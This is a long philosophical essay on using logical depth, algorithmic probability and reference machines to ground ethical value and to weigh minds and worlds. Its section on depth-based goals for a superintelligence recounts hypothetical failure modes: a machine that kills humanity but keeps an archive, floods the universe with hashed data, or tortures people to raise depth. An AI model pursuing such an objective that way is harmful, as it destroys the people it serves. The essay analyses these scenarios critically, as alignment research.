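Changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but running times are less stable, and there is no "right" model of computation for counting steps. On a machine with a built-in instruction for multiplying huge numbers, the digits of π would be shallower, while a novel might be as deep as before. In *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) suggest this dependence on the machine as one reason why Kolmogorov never published his promised study of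 complexity with a time limit.

According to Zwirn and Delahaye, Bennett considers only "fast" universal machines, which can simulate any other machine with a slowdown of at most a constant factor. The depths of an object on two such machines therefore differ by at most a constant factor, after a small adjustment to s. This is enough to prove general theorems about very deep strings. But if two books have depths of 100 and 80, a factor of 1.3 is enough to reverse their order.

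Semenov and colleagues describe how measuring time on an astronomically coarse scale makes the choice of machine almost irrelevant. The kth mark is the longest time that any halting program of up to k bits runs. But some halting programs of a few hundred bits run for more steps than the universe has had time for, so novels and noise would presumably be equally shallow on this scale.

Okamoto (2019), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, lists several alternatives to depth and reports that there is no agreed measure of organised complexity. Semenov and colleagues discuss one alternative, Moshe Koppel's "sophistication", which is the length of the part of an object's description that captures its structure rather than its accidental details. The digits of π have little sophistication because their whole program is short, though they are deeper than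 noise. Vidal and Delahaye accept that an ethics based on a measure other than depth would give somewhat different results.

They rejected Kolmogorov complexity because it ranks noise above things we care about, so they are testing measures against values they already hold. Ross and Hooker tested moral principles in much the same way, and the method is reasonable. But it makes the case for depth depend on how well depth fits our judgements about hard cases.

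### Three imperatives and a library

Vidal and Delahaye propose three imperatives: to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A mathematician who proves a theorem augments organised complexity. Publishing the theorem in a book makes it less likely to disappear, founding a library protects the book, and supporting a government that funds libraries through taxes protects the library. The third imperative therefore gives value to things with little depth of their own, such as a library's security system.

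To increase complexity, we need to know which total to increase. Vidal and Delahaye imagine dividing the universe into components, such as people, countries or galaxies, and describe five possible goals. Suppose a library has two copies of a book of depth 100 and one copy of a book of depth 80, and has to lose one volume. Assume that the depths of different books add up and that a second copy adds nothing, so the library's total depth is 180.

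| Conception | What to maximise | Result if a duplicate goes | Result if the other book goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | the depth of the whole collection | 180 | 100 |
| Additive | the sum of the separate depths | 180 | 200 |
| Egalitarian | the smallest depth | 80 | 100 |
| Elitist | the greatest depth | 100 | 100 |
| Nashian | the product of the depths | 8,000 | 10,000 |

On the global conception, the library should give up a duplicate. On the additive, egalitarian and Nashian conceptions, it should give up its only copy of the other book. On the elitist conception it doesn't matter. (The egalitarian and Nashian figures leave the lost volume out of the count. If it remains as a component with a depth of 0, those two are ties as well.)

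Vidal and Delahaye say elsewhere that destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one, which fits the global conception. But they decline to choose among the five. They say that each has arguments in its favour, and that anyone who wants to maximise happiness faces the same choice between totals, averages and minimums.

That is true, but the disagreement about the library is about what has value, not how to distribute it. People who argue about total and average happiness usually agree that each person's happiness counts for something, while the global and additive conceptions differ over whether a second copy has any value at all. The additive answer also depends on how we divide the world into components, which the definition of depth doesn't determine. If the whole library is one component, the sum of the separate depths is just the depth of the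 collection, and the library should give up a duplicate after all.

### Geniuses, blank canvases and Bitcoin

Vidal and Delahaye admit that applying their ethics strictly would, at first sight, make a genius more valuable than an average person. They set this ranking aside because we generally assume that all human lives have equal value, and because equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and so with social efficiency. If equal rights matter only because efficient societies produce more complexity, then a hospital that could secretly favour geniuses without upsetting anyone should do so. If equal rights matter even when they don't increase complexity, then equality is a second value that doesn't come from depth.

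They are more consistent about dictatorship. They say we should prefer totalitarian societies if those were better at preserving and creating organised complexity, but they think democracies are better at it.

Copies are less of a problem for endangered species. A member of a species with only a few survivors has complexity that would be very hard to recover, whereas a member of a common species has millions of near-duplicates. This matches what many conservationists think. But the same reasoning implies that, on the global conception, the death of an animal from a common species involves almost no loss of value, however the animal dies.

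Art is harder to account for. A blank white canvas is shallow, but Vidal and Delahaye suggest that the computational content of minimalist art may lie in the new relations it establishes between the work and the world. If so, we are measuring the canvas together with part of the world, and somebody has to decide which part. Mondol discusses an example from the computer scientist Simon Colton, in which a viewer comes to prefer one of two similar paintings of random dots after learning that the dots in that one depict the painter's personal relationships. If the dots really are random, both patterns are shallow. Mondol concedes that depth leaves out cultural context and the observer's perspective.

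Vidal and Delahaye also expect that people who enjoy airport novels would still rather save the last copy of a Nobel prize-winning novel than the last copy of an airport novel. Most of us probably would. But nobody has estimated the depth of either book, so we are inferring the depth from the prize.

Something similar happens with tables of prime numbers, which they say were worth keeping in the nineteenth century but are not now, because computers can quickly regenerate them. Computers made such a table easier to replace but did not change its depth, which is a mathematical fact.

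Their example of a direct link between depth and intrinsic value is the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of payments in that currency. The blockchain is deep. Before adding a block, a computer has to find a number that passes a certain test, and the only known way is trial and error. If that takes about 2⁷⁰ attempts, a program that repeats the search can be about 70 bits shorter than one that copies the number, but takes enormously longer to run.

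In *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, a survey of computational ethics, Zenil (2018) objects that this activity increases the depth of the world without evident benefit and wastes a lot of electricity. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that the electricity might have supported something richer. But if computation is what counts, it isn't obvious that a school would make better use of the electricity.

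Zenil suggests that, taken to its limit, the approach would require people to devote all their resources to computing a sequence Bennett called K₀, in which each digit records whether a particular program halts. Ω encodes the same facts, but Bennett classes it as shallow because its digits are random. So Ω, on which Newsome based a standard of right action, would have almost no value in an ethics of depth.

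Finally, Vidal and Delahaye ask where an object's history begins. The computation in a human being could start with the person's birth, the parents' birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. They reply that measures based on energy have the same problem. The formal definition does give an answer. It starts from a nearly incompressible program and nothing else, so in effect the history goes back to the origin of the universe.

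But then all living things have much the same depth. Bennett points out that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history. If depth had built up evenly over four billion years of evolution, forty years of a person's life would account for one part in a hundred million. Killing that person would remove at most that fraction of the world's depth, because other people would still contain the rest.

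We could instead measure depth relative to something we take as given, such as a newborn baby or the human genome. A person's own experiences would then make up much more of the total, but we would have to choose what to take as given.

### Pain that leaves no trace

Vidal and Delahaye hold that hurting a human being is bad because it damages the person's structural richness or makes the person less effective. Suppose that surgeons can operate on a patient with or without an anaesthetic, and that in either case a drug will later remove every trace of the experience from the patient's brain. Depth depends on the computation needed to produce a structure, regardless of whether anyone suffered in the process, so the patient is equally deep afterwards whether or not the operation was agonising.

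They reply that they can explain the value of happiness without making it fundamental. Pleasure and pain evolved to help organisms survive and reproduce, and so to preserve their own complexity. Stress makes animals less fit to reproduce, while happy people tend to develop their abilities and relationships. All this may be true, but on this account pain is bad only because of its effects. If a patient has three hours to live, morphine will not help them survive, reproduce or develop new abilities, but most people think that relieving their pain is still worthwhile.

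Zenil likewise complains that depth offers little guidance on whether to torture an animal, give money to charity or kill a neighbour. It is clearer about whether to build museums and fund science. Zenil compares several frameworks, and rates the maximising of depth as medium at explaining our behaviour and weak at telling us what to do. The rule of minimising unnecessary pain gets medium and strong. (Only Zenil's own proposal, a hybrid with different principles for local and global questions, gets strong on both.)

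These ratings are only one writer's judgement, but Zenil also argues more generally that the ethics of depth is too easy to defend. Suppose we are deciding whether to have more children. Each child may add depth, though less than proportionally, because people have so much in common. But a larger population may exhaust the resources that future complexity needs. Whatever we decide, a defender can always say that depth will increase in the long run in ways nobody can foresee. Zenil compares this defence to religious appeals to a greater plan.

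Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that no program can compute logical depth. They reply that the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which people approximate for practical purposes such as filtering spam. Researchers have made early attempts to approximate depth as well. Mondol describes a study by Zenil, Delahaye and Cédric Gaucherel, who found that complex but non-random images took longer to decompress than plain ones.

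The fact that depth is uncomputable seems insufficient reason to reject the theory, since nobody can measure happiness exactly either. But the errors would be lopsided. According to Bennett, we can prove with exponential effort that a deep object is deep, but we can't prove that a shallow object is shallow. Under this theory, a curator could in principle prove that a manuscript deserved protection, but could never prove that a heap of rubbish did not.

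### Entropy in the infosphere

Luciano Floridi's information ethics, an older theory, also gives moral standing to objects as well as people. Floridi treats everything that exists as an informational entity and calls all these entities together the infosphere. Floridi's four principles, as Zenil lists them, are that we ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere, ought to prevent it, ought to remove it, and ought to promote the flourishing of informational entities and of the infosphere as a whole.

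Zenil objects that entropy depends on which feature we choose to measure. Books arranged by colour are ordered for a decorator but disordered for someone looking for an author. Low entropy can also be trivial, as in a string of identical digits.

Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational entities, which is a moral idea from the start. These objections would be serious if he meant the entropy of physics or of Claude Shannon's information theory. The drawback of his definition is that it comes with no formula, which is why Vidal and Delahaye think depth is an improvement.

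The theories also differ about noise. Floridi holds that every entity, even a page of random letters, deserves at least minimal respect, while in an ethics of depth the page has almost no value. They are more similar on pain. Floridi holds that entropy is more fundamental than suffering, so he too has to explain what is wrong with pain by reference to something else.

### Depth as a goal for a superintelligence

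Depth has also attracted people who want to specify a goal for a very powerful machine. *Proposal*, a 2014 LessWrong post by Sebastian Benthall, asks what such a machine could maximise without wiping out humanity. Maximising depth itself seemed dangerous to Benthall because the machine might turn people into better computers, so the post introduces relative depth. Here u describes the universe at some future time, h describes humanity now, D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is the time needed to compute u given h.

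The first version of the goal was to maximise D(u/h)/D(u). In the discussion Benthall came to think that the formula was wrong, and replaced it in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* with

$$g(u)=D(u)-D(u/h)$$

The quantity g is meant to be large when the work humanity has already done saves a lot of time in computing the future. The table gives invented figures for three possible futures, with a D(h) of 600.

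| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 600 |
| Alien crystals replace everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone is dead, but a vault contains a full record of humanity | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The first formula gives the crystals the highest score. The second correctly gives them the lowest, but it doesn't distinguish a living civilisation from the vault. This problem would arise with other figures too. Benthall noted in the earlier discussion that, roughly speaking, knowing h can't save more time than it takes to compute h. So g can never be much more than D(h), and a machine can reach that limit by keeping a good archive.

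One commenter reached a similar conclusion by another route, predicting that the machine would repeatedly scramble the description of humanity with a hash function (a standard procedure for turning data into random-looking digits) and fill the universe with the output. Benthall replied that repeating one output would limit the universe's depth. The commenter answered that the machine would keep hashing instead. The result would be deep, and easier to compute for someone who had h, but nobody would be alive in it.

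Another commenter pointed out that human brains are inefficient computers, so the quickest way to compute almost any future would bypass them. Benthall suggested measuring depth on a reference machine that simulates physics, since no computer built within our physics could then take a short cut. Whether the goal favoured living people would therefore depend partly on the choice of machine.

A critic of the first version supposed that people might generate the most depth when they are in agony, because agony makes them think frantically, and that the machine would therefore create many people and torture them. The critic also doubted that the formula could even show that it is better not to stub one's toe. Benthall replied that the aim was only to keep humanity in existence, and that humanity has survived many stubbed toes. The critic thought that keeping humanity in existence was the harder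 problem, because the formula would have to rank human survival above every alternative that a powerful intelligence might think of, and the vault suggests that the critic was right.

Another objection was that the proposal depends almost entirely on h. If we can give the machine a description that includes everything important about humanity, why not just tell it never to let what is described there cease to exist? Benthall answered that describing everything that might matter is easier than specifying what is essential. The commenter replied that the simpler instruction could use the same description.

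## Can algorithmic probability say how much each mind or world counts?

An ethics of depth has trouble explaining what is wrong with pain, because it puts something else in the place of welfare. A more modest proposal keeps an ordinary theory of welfare, on which pain is bad because it hurts, and uses algorithmic information theory only to decide how much each mind's welfare counts. The value of everything that happens is then a weighted sum:

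$$V=\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,u_i$$

Here uᵢ is the welfare of mind i, and ℓᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest program that singles that mind out. An ordinary utilitarian gives every mind a weight of 1 instead.

Suppose that singling out Nadia takes 1,300 bits and singling out Olek takes 1,310. Each extra bit halves a person's weight, so Olek's weight is 1/1,024 of Nadia's. If they have equally bad headaches, sparing Nadia one minute of hers is worth as much as sparing Olek about seventeen hours of his.

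### An address for every observer

Defenders of the idea expect the shortest program to have two parts. One simulates a universe, and the other finds the observer in it and reads off what that observer is experiencing. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, explains why this should be shorter than describing the experience directly. A human brain can store at least a petabyte, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and a brain state put together at random would take roughly that many bits to describe. The laws of physics may fit into a short program, though, and an address within the universe is short too. About 330 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe. Instructions for reading the brain would add to this. (Leuenberger assumes for simplicity that physics is deterministic. If it isn't, the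 program may also need a long record of how random events turned out.)

Within one universe, the part of the program that simulates physics is the same for everybody. If that part takes 1,000 bits, Nadia's address takes 300, and Olek's takes 310, then only the address lengths affect how much one counts relative to the other.

Wei Dai first proposed the scheme in the late 1990s on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, wrote some of the few summaries of it. The scheme is usually called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption", the assumption that you should think of your present moment of experience as drawn at random from all such moments. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011, after Dai had given it up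 for updateless decision theory.

Marcus Hutter arrived at the two-part description from physics. A program that generates every possible universe can be very short, but it is useless as a theory of everything because it predicts nothing in particular. Hutter's remedy, as Leuenberger summarises it, is to add the length of the program that locates the observer to the length of the theory, and to minimise the sum. Locating an observer among all possible universes takes an extremely long program, so the theory that generates everything loses the advantage of being short.

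Hutter was concerned with what an observer should expect to see. Christiano shared that concern, but he also wanted a probability for every possible experience so that he could apply his existing preferences about gambles to a universe containing many observers he cared about.

### Finite totals for infinite worlds

The weights solve a problem with infinite populations. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, their total welfare is undefined, and helping one more person leaves it undefined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined UDASSA at length and is mostly sceptical of it, thinks its handling of infinities is the best reason to tolerate its oddities.

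The addresses form a prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality their weights add up to at most 1. If each person's welfare lies between −1 and 1, so does the weighted total, however many people there are. For example, an endless row of planets with one inhabitant each could have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

| Who is happy (1) and who is miserable (−1) | Weighted total |
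|---|---|
| Everyone is happy | 1 |
| Only the first three are happy | 3/4 |
| Only those on odd-numbered planets are happy | 1/3 |
| Only those on even-numbered planets are happy | −1/3 |

We can now rank all four worlds, which ordinary addition can't do. But the second world, with three happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, ranks above the third, where half the people are happy. The last two worlds differ only in which planet the numbering starts from.

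Weights based on shortest programs would shrink more slowly than these, and a planet with a round number might outweigh its neighbours. But under any choice of weights, the total can be finite only if nearly everybody counts for almost nothing. If the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than a million people can have a weight above a millionth, and a similar limit applies to any other threshold.

### From one mind to another

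Leuenberger tries to derive how much one mind should care about another. The derivation uses mind-states, snapshots of a brain detailed enough to include how much pleasure and suffering it contains. The utility of a mind-state, u(b), is its pleasure minus its suffering. Leuenberger says little else about this function because the formulas work for any utility function.

There are three main assumptions:

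1. A universal machine running a random program produces a sequence of mind-states. The probability that the sequence begins with x is therefore M(x), as in Solomonoff induction. The sequence need not be in order of time or belong to one person.
2. An agent in mind-state a does not know its position in the sequence, and gives position n the probability m(n). Positions with short descriptions are therefore more probable.
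3. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities at all positions, with position n discounted by m(n).

If σₙ is the mind-state at position n, the agent's expected total utility is

$$V(a)=E\Big[\sum_n m(n)\,u(\sigma_n)\,\Big|\,a\Big]=\sum_b w(b\mid a)\,u(b)$$

The right-hand side regroups the same terms so that each possible mind-state b appears once. The weight of b, w(b|a), is the discounted number of times the agent should expect b to occur in the sequence, given that a occurs in it.

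To find this weight, Leuenberger considers the chance that a random program produces a sequence containing both mind-states, at positions also chosen by simplicity. Up to a constant factor, that is m(a, b), the algorithmic probability of the pair. The chance of finding a alone is about m(a). Dividing one by the other gives

$$w(b\mid a)\approx\frac{m(a,b)}{m(a)}\approx 2^{-K(b\mid a)}$$

where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b when given a. If m(a) were 1/1,000 and m(a, b) were 1/8,000, for example, b would have a weight of about 1/8. Leuenberger says that the result holds up to a constant factor. This is slightly too strong, because the rule that connects the complexity of a pair to the complexity of its members has an extra term that grows with the logarithm of K(a). But it is close enough to show the main consequence, which is that mind-states get more weight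 the easier it is to compute them from one's own.

Leuenberger applies this to what Henry Sidgwick called the profoundest problem of ethics, whether it is more rational to pursue one's own happiness or everybody's. The test is the average weight an agent should give to other people's later mind-states, divided by the average weight for the agent's own later mind-states. If this ratio is close to 1, utilitarianism is more rational, and if it is very close to 0, egoism is.

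Leuenberger leaves the calculation to future research, and a small difference in the number of bits would greatly change the weights. Suppose that getting from Nadia's mind today to her mind tomorrow takes 1,200 bits. If getting from her mind today to Olek's mind tomorrow takes 1,203 bits, he has an eighth of the weight of her future self. If it takes 1,230 bits, he has about a billionth.

Algorithmic probability can give a rough estimate. A program given Nadia's present mind-state could find her future self by simulating the universe, searching for that state and moving forward one day. To find a stranger instead, it would have to specify one of about eight billion people, which takes about 33 more bits if all are equally easy to specify. Each stranger would then have less than a billionth of the weight of Nadia's future self, which is egoism by Leuenberger's test. But together the strangers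 would weigh about as much as her future self. An egoist who accepted these figures would still have to give up a day of happiness to make everybody else happy for slightly more than a day.

Most of the moral content of this derivation comes from the third assumption, which makes the welfare of every mind-state in the sequence part of the agent's own total utility, whoever the mind-state belongs to. An egoist could multiply each term by 1 if the mind-state is the egoist's own and by 0 if it isn't, and the rest of the mathematics would still work. Leuenberger considers a related objection, that someone could reverse the sign of everybody else's utility, and replies that such a utility function is more complex because it has to single out one agent. The same reply would count against the egoist. But it wouldn't exclude a function that treats everyone's pain as good, including the agent's own,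 since that takes only a minus sign. The reply also assumes that simpler values are more rational, which the first two assumptions don't imply.

Some people worried that they would have to stop caring about loved ones whose minds were too unlike their own. Leuenberger answers that an agent's attachment to a loved one also affects the agent's own future utility. That is true, but it makes the loved one matter in the way a favourite possession does, through their effect on the agent's utility.

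### Minds that are hard to find

The average address may be longer for minds that run on one kind of hardware than on another. Leuenberger proves that as the average algorithmic probability of artificial minds, given the physical history of the universe, approaches zero, so does the weight a human should give them. On this view, people could build hardware on which minds were extremely hard to locate and then "exploit them fully to optimize our welfare". Leuenberger thinks artificial minds should have appropriate rights until someone has built such hardware and done the calculation.

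The argument does not imply that the artificial minds suffer less. Their utility could be as low as any tortured human's, but it would be multiplied by a small number. Leuenberger suggests that they would be a kind of philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. That would change the moral question. But an address specifies where a mind is and how to read it, and the derivation gives no reason to think that experiences weaken as addresses get longer.

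Leuenberger's version of the simulation argument uses the same quantity. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, we are probably simulated. Leuenberger multiplies the number of people in each group by the group's average algorithmic probability. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, but their addresses are 20 bits longer, the probability of being simulated is only about 0.1 per cent. Algorithmic probability therefore helps determine both how likely someone is to be a certain kind of mind and how much that kind of mind matters, though a person could accept the first use without accepting the second.

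### A utility function for every universe

Kosoy also combines a utility function with the universal prior, but doesn't start from individual minds. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a universe is any infinite string of 0s and 1s, and the agent maximises

$$E[U]=\int U(x)\,dM(x)$$

which is the average of its utility function over all universes, weighted by Solomonoff's measure. The function U must be bounded so that this average exists.

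Kosoy's example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the board in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. So that the agent can value gliders outside that one universe, Kosoy chooses a way of translating any string into a history of such a grid. The agent then values strings whose translation obeys the rule in many cells and contains many gliders in those cells. Human values might have the same form, with a description of people and their feelings in place of the grid. An agent with such values would care about anything from which a short program could decode a person, including a brain simulated on a computer.

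Any part of a universe can also be the beginning of another string, so Kosoy does not need to add a separate weight for each part. Skipping the first n seconds takes about K(n) bits, so a moment's weight depends on how short a program can specify its date. The trillionth second might take 25 fewer bits to specify than a typical second close to it, which would give it about 30 million times the weight.

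In the comments, Kosoy defended giving less weight to remote places, because otherwise Boltzmann brains would dominate everything. These brains form by chance from randomly moving particles, and they would vastly outnumber ordinary brains in a universe that lasts long enough. A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, accepted that some penalty for remoteness was necessary but not that it had to be this one, and doubted that anyone should care much more about distant moments that happen to have short addresses. Perhaps Solomonoff's measure only limits how much a finite being can care about each part of reality, without settling how much it should care.

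Kosoy then suggested imagining reality as a universal machine that literally runs on random bits, so that easily located moments occur more often. The commenter asked how anyone could know this, and why only the machine's output should count. A program that prints a late part of a history has to compute everything before it, and people might be suffering in the part that isn't printed. Kosoy acknowledged that these questions were easier to answer on the opposite view, that only the product of the measure and the utility function has meaning. On that view the weights are part of the agent's values, as is its fondness for gliders.

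Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, puts simplicity in another place. Preference utilitarianism holds that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and Oesterheld wants to define it for a world that consists only of cells changing state. Nobody has labelled any of the cells as an agent, so the theory has to infer what each arrangement of cells wants. For an arrangement s and a possible utility function u, Bayes' theorem gives

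$$P(u\mid s)\propto P(s\mid u)\,P(u)$$

P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions u, and P(s|u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have chosen the arrangement s. The welfare of s is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by P(u|s). The value of a world is the sum of the welfare of every arrangement that ever exists in it.

Suppose a thermostat either has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees or has no goal, with prior probabilities of 1 and 99 per cent. A designer with that goal would choose this arrangement one time in a hundred, and a designer with no goal would choose it one time in a million. The probability that the thermostat has the goal is then 99 per cent. A rock almost certainly has no goal, so it has almost no influence on which world is better. But the thermostat's goal gets nearly full weight, as a person's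 would. Simplicity helps determine what each thing wants, but it doesn't directly affect how much that thing counts.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the theory assumes we should add up everyone's welfare, and that somebody must supply both probability distributions, one of which depends on the unsettled question of what counts as a rational choice. Like the bargain between distant agents, the theory also doesn't specify the units of each utility function. The trivial preferences of simple agents might determine which worlds are better, and Oesterheld says that such a result could be a reason to revise or discard the theory. The sum may also diverge, or depend on the order in which we add its terms.

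### When there is no limit to what is at stake

Weighting whole worlds by their algorithmic probability does not prevent divergence. A few extra bits in a program can increase the value of the world it produces far more than they lower that world's probability, as with moral theories that multiply all their values by a huge number. If adding ten bits to a program increases the number of happy people in its world from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the larger world is about a thousandth as probable but contains 10⁹⁹⁰ times as much happiness.

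Peter de Blanc proved a general result of this kind in 2007. Suppose an agent gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its observations, and these probabilities do not fall faster than every computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable, the expected utility of its actions is defined only if the utility function is bounded. The universal prior meets both conditions on the probabilities, so an agent that uses it with an unbounded computable utility function cannot rank its options by expected utility.

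*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note on the same problem, describes a program that copies all of an agent's past observations and then simulates one long, happy life over and over. Past evidence can't rule this program out, because it contains that evidence word for word. The number of repetitions is f(m), where f grows extraordinarily fast and m is a number the program includes. Writing m takes about log₂ m bits, so the probability of the program is proportional to 1/m, and expected utility includes the sum

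$$\sum_m\frac{f(m)}{m}$$

which has no limit. Such an agent would be permanently open to what LessWrong writers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to create an unimaginable number of happy people in return. However unlikely the promise is, the number can be large enough to make up for it.

Weighting minds as well as worlds does prevent this, if there is a limit to how well or badly one mind's life can go. Each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people needs an address, so together they can have no more weight than the program for their world. The note mentions a similar solution, in which agents treat themselves as random members of the population and so doubt that they are the one person on whom so many others depend. It adds that this solution has a gap, because a hypothesis could fill the world with beings who have welfare but never make decisions, and someone deciding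 whether to pay could not have been one of them.

The mugging fails because the weights limit how much value a population can have, and the same limit would apply if the stranger were telling the truth. In a world that already contains a few happy people with short addresses, neither creating a trillion more nor torturing a trillion people with long addresses would change the total value much.

### Landmarks and thick wires

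The length of an address also depends on things unrelated to anyone's welfare. "The person beside the largest monument in the galaxy" might be a short address, so people who lived there would count for more. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a LessWrong post, warns that any formal weighting is vulnerable to tricks such as an "obelisk race", in which civilisations build ever larger monuments to make themselves easier to find. Each civilisation can then increase the value the formula assigns to the universe without making anybody happier.

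Identical minds raise another difficulty. Christiano imagined running a simulation of a person on a computer two atoms thick, then splitting it into two computers, each one atom thick. He did not want the split itself to be morally important. If an address points to one layer of atoms, the thick computer already has two addresses, so the simulated person has the same total weight before and after the split.

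Dai pointed out the drawback that moving the person from a thick computer to a thin one would halve this weight. The move would then be as bad as flipping a coin and shutting the simulation down on heads, even though the person would notice nothing. Another commenter replied that an address might instead locate the computer once and then follow it through time. Such an address would stay almost the same length if the computer lost a layer, so thickness would hardly matter.

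Which of them is right depends on the shortest program, which nobody knows. Carlsmith doubts that this program even has two separate parts, because it might save bits by using the same digits to specify both the physics and the address. If it does have two parts, the address could use coordinates, causes, birth order or something no human has thought of. Carlsmith concludes that we are close to clueless about what the weights would be. We could not say which of two patients in neighbouring hospital beds should count for more, whereas other uncomputable ideals are often useful because people can approximate them. Changing the reference machine could also reverse the order. A doctor would presumably treat the patients as equals, as they would have without the theory.

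### Being someone and caring about them

If we could calculate all the addresses, we would have a probability of being each person. That would still leave open whether we should care about people in proportion to those probabilities.

If only two people exist and their experiences are identical, each might reasonably assign probability 1/2 to being the one on the left. If both have a headache, there are two full headaches. Adding a third person with the same experiences would reduce each probability to 1/3 without making anyone's headache less painful.

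Carlsmith makes a similar point with a bet. Someone wakes up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other awakening, and uses the length of the room numbers to calculate a 75 per cent probability of being in room 1. A bet pays 30 dollars in room 1 and costs 70 in room 2. Its expected value is 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70, or 5 dollars, so the sleeper accepts it both times and loses 40 dollars overall. The person in room 2 is just as real as the person in room 1, and it is hard to see why either should expect a small number on the door.

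There is a respectable argument for weighting moral concern by probability. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement is the choice a self-interested person would make without knowing whose life they were going to lead. Such a person would maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, weighted by the probability of being each of them. But Harsanyi gave everyone the same probability to make the choice impartial, not because he had discovered how likely anyone is to be anyone else. If the probabilities favoured people with short addresses, the chooser would sacrifice the rest, and the choice would no longer plausibly model morality.

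Dai once described being torn between thinking that the numbers measure how much each moment of experience exists and thinking that they measure only how much he cared about it. If some pains exist less than others, perhaps they are less bad. But neither people with long addresses nor anyone who met them would notice that they existed less, so it is unclear what evidence could support the first view. If the numbers measure only how much someone cares, there is nothing to discover, but they also can't ground anything. Carlsmith compares caring more about people with short addresses to caring more about people with blond hair, which is a consistent but bad preference.

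*An attempted synthesis* accepts that the weights are a matter of preference and concludes that they needn't follow simplicity. Its author, who does not believe in objective morality, guesses that only about 0.1 per cent of their concern goes to worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, and the rest to worlds picked out by human concepts such as drama and beauty. Each part of this concern has a fixed maximum, so learning that there are a hundred times as many stars would not make it a hundred times as important. The post also argues that simplicity only seems a natural basis for concern because physics has already turned out to be simple. It says it would be strange to walk away from a voice in a burning bush announcing that the world was designed for justice and full of miracles, because one had decided in advance to care only about simple worlds.

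Even the most ambitious theory of what an observer should expect leaves these questions open. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) treats observers' momentary states as fundamental and uses universal induction to predict which state is likely to come next. On this view, the external world is an approximate pattern in those states. Müller concludes that people should never bet on being Boltzmann brains, however many there are, and that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the simulated people's lives as they experience them.

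*Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki 2024, revised August 2026) argues that switching off a simulation can't be assumed harmless just because its inhabitants might continue in some other form. A law about which states are likely to follow does not assign anyone welfare, rights or moral status, so ethical conclusions need further premises about these. Sienicki also notes that the theory's rigorous results so far come from a preliminary model in which observers never forget anything. Before switching off a simulation, a company would need to know whether someone in it will next feel joy, or be conscious at all, but Müller says the theory does not directly address those questions.

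## Does the choice of reference machine make the answers arbitrary?

The length of an address, the length of a shortest program and the digits of Ω all depend on the choice of reference machine. Algorithmic information theory works equally well with any universal machine. But for any two objects, some universal machines give the first a shorter program than the second, and others do the reverse. A moral verdict that depends on which object is simpler, or by how much, therefore depends on a choice that the theory leaves open. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists this among the puzzles about Solomonoff's method, because it is confusing for a formal version of Ockham's razor to have a free parameter.

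### A machine made to order

It is easy to build a machine that favours a particular object. Take any universal machine U and any object x, and define a new machine V by

$$V(0)=x,\qquad V(1p)=U(p)$$

On program 0, V prints x. On a program that begins with 1, it ignores the 1 and does whatever U would do with the rest. V is universal, because it can do everything U can at the cost of one extra digit, and its programs are still prefix-free. But now

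$$K_V(x)=1,\qquad m_V(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,m_U(x),\qquad \Omega_V=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\Omega_U$$

Every other object becomes one bit more complex and loses half its algorithmic probability. If V instead runs forever on program 0, Ω is halved. The table shows what happens to the toy machine when x is B.

| | Toy machine | Program 0 prints B | Program 0 runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(A) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
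| K(B) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| m(A) | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| m(B) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Ω | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| Ω in binary | 0.111 | 0.1111 | 0.0111 |

The construction puts a new digit at the front of Ω. This digit is 1 if program 0 halts and 0 if it doesn't, so even the first digit of Ω depends on the machine. By repeating the construction, we can make Ω begin with any finite string of digits.

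Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example where x is the record of a million coin tosses. The algorithmic probability of x is about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine, but more than 1/2 on V.

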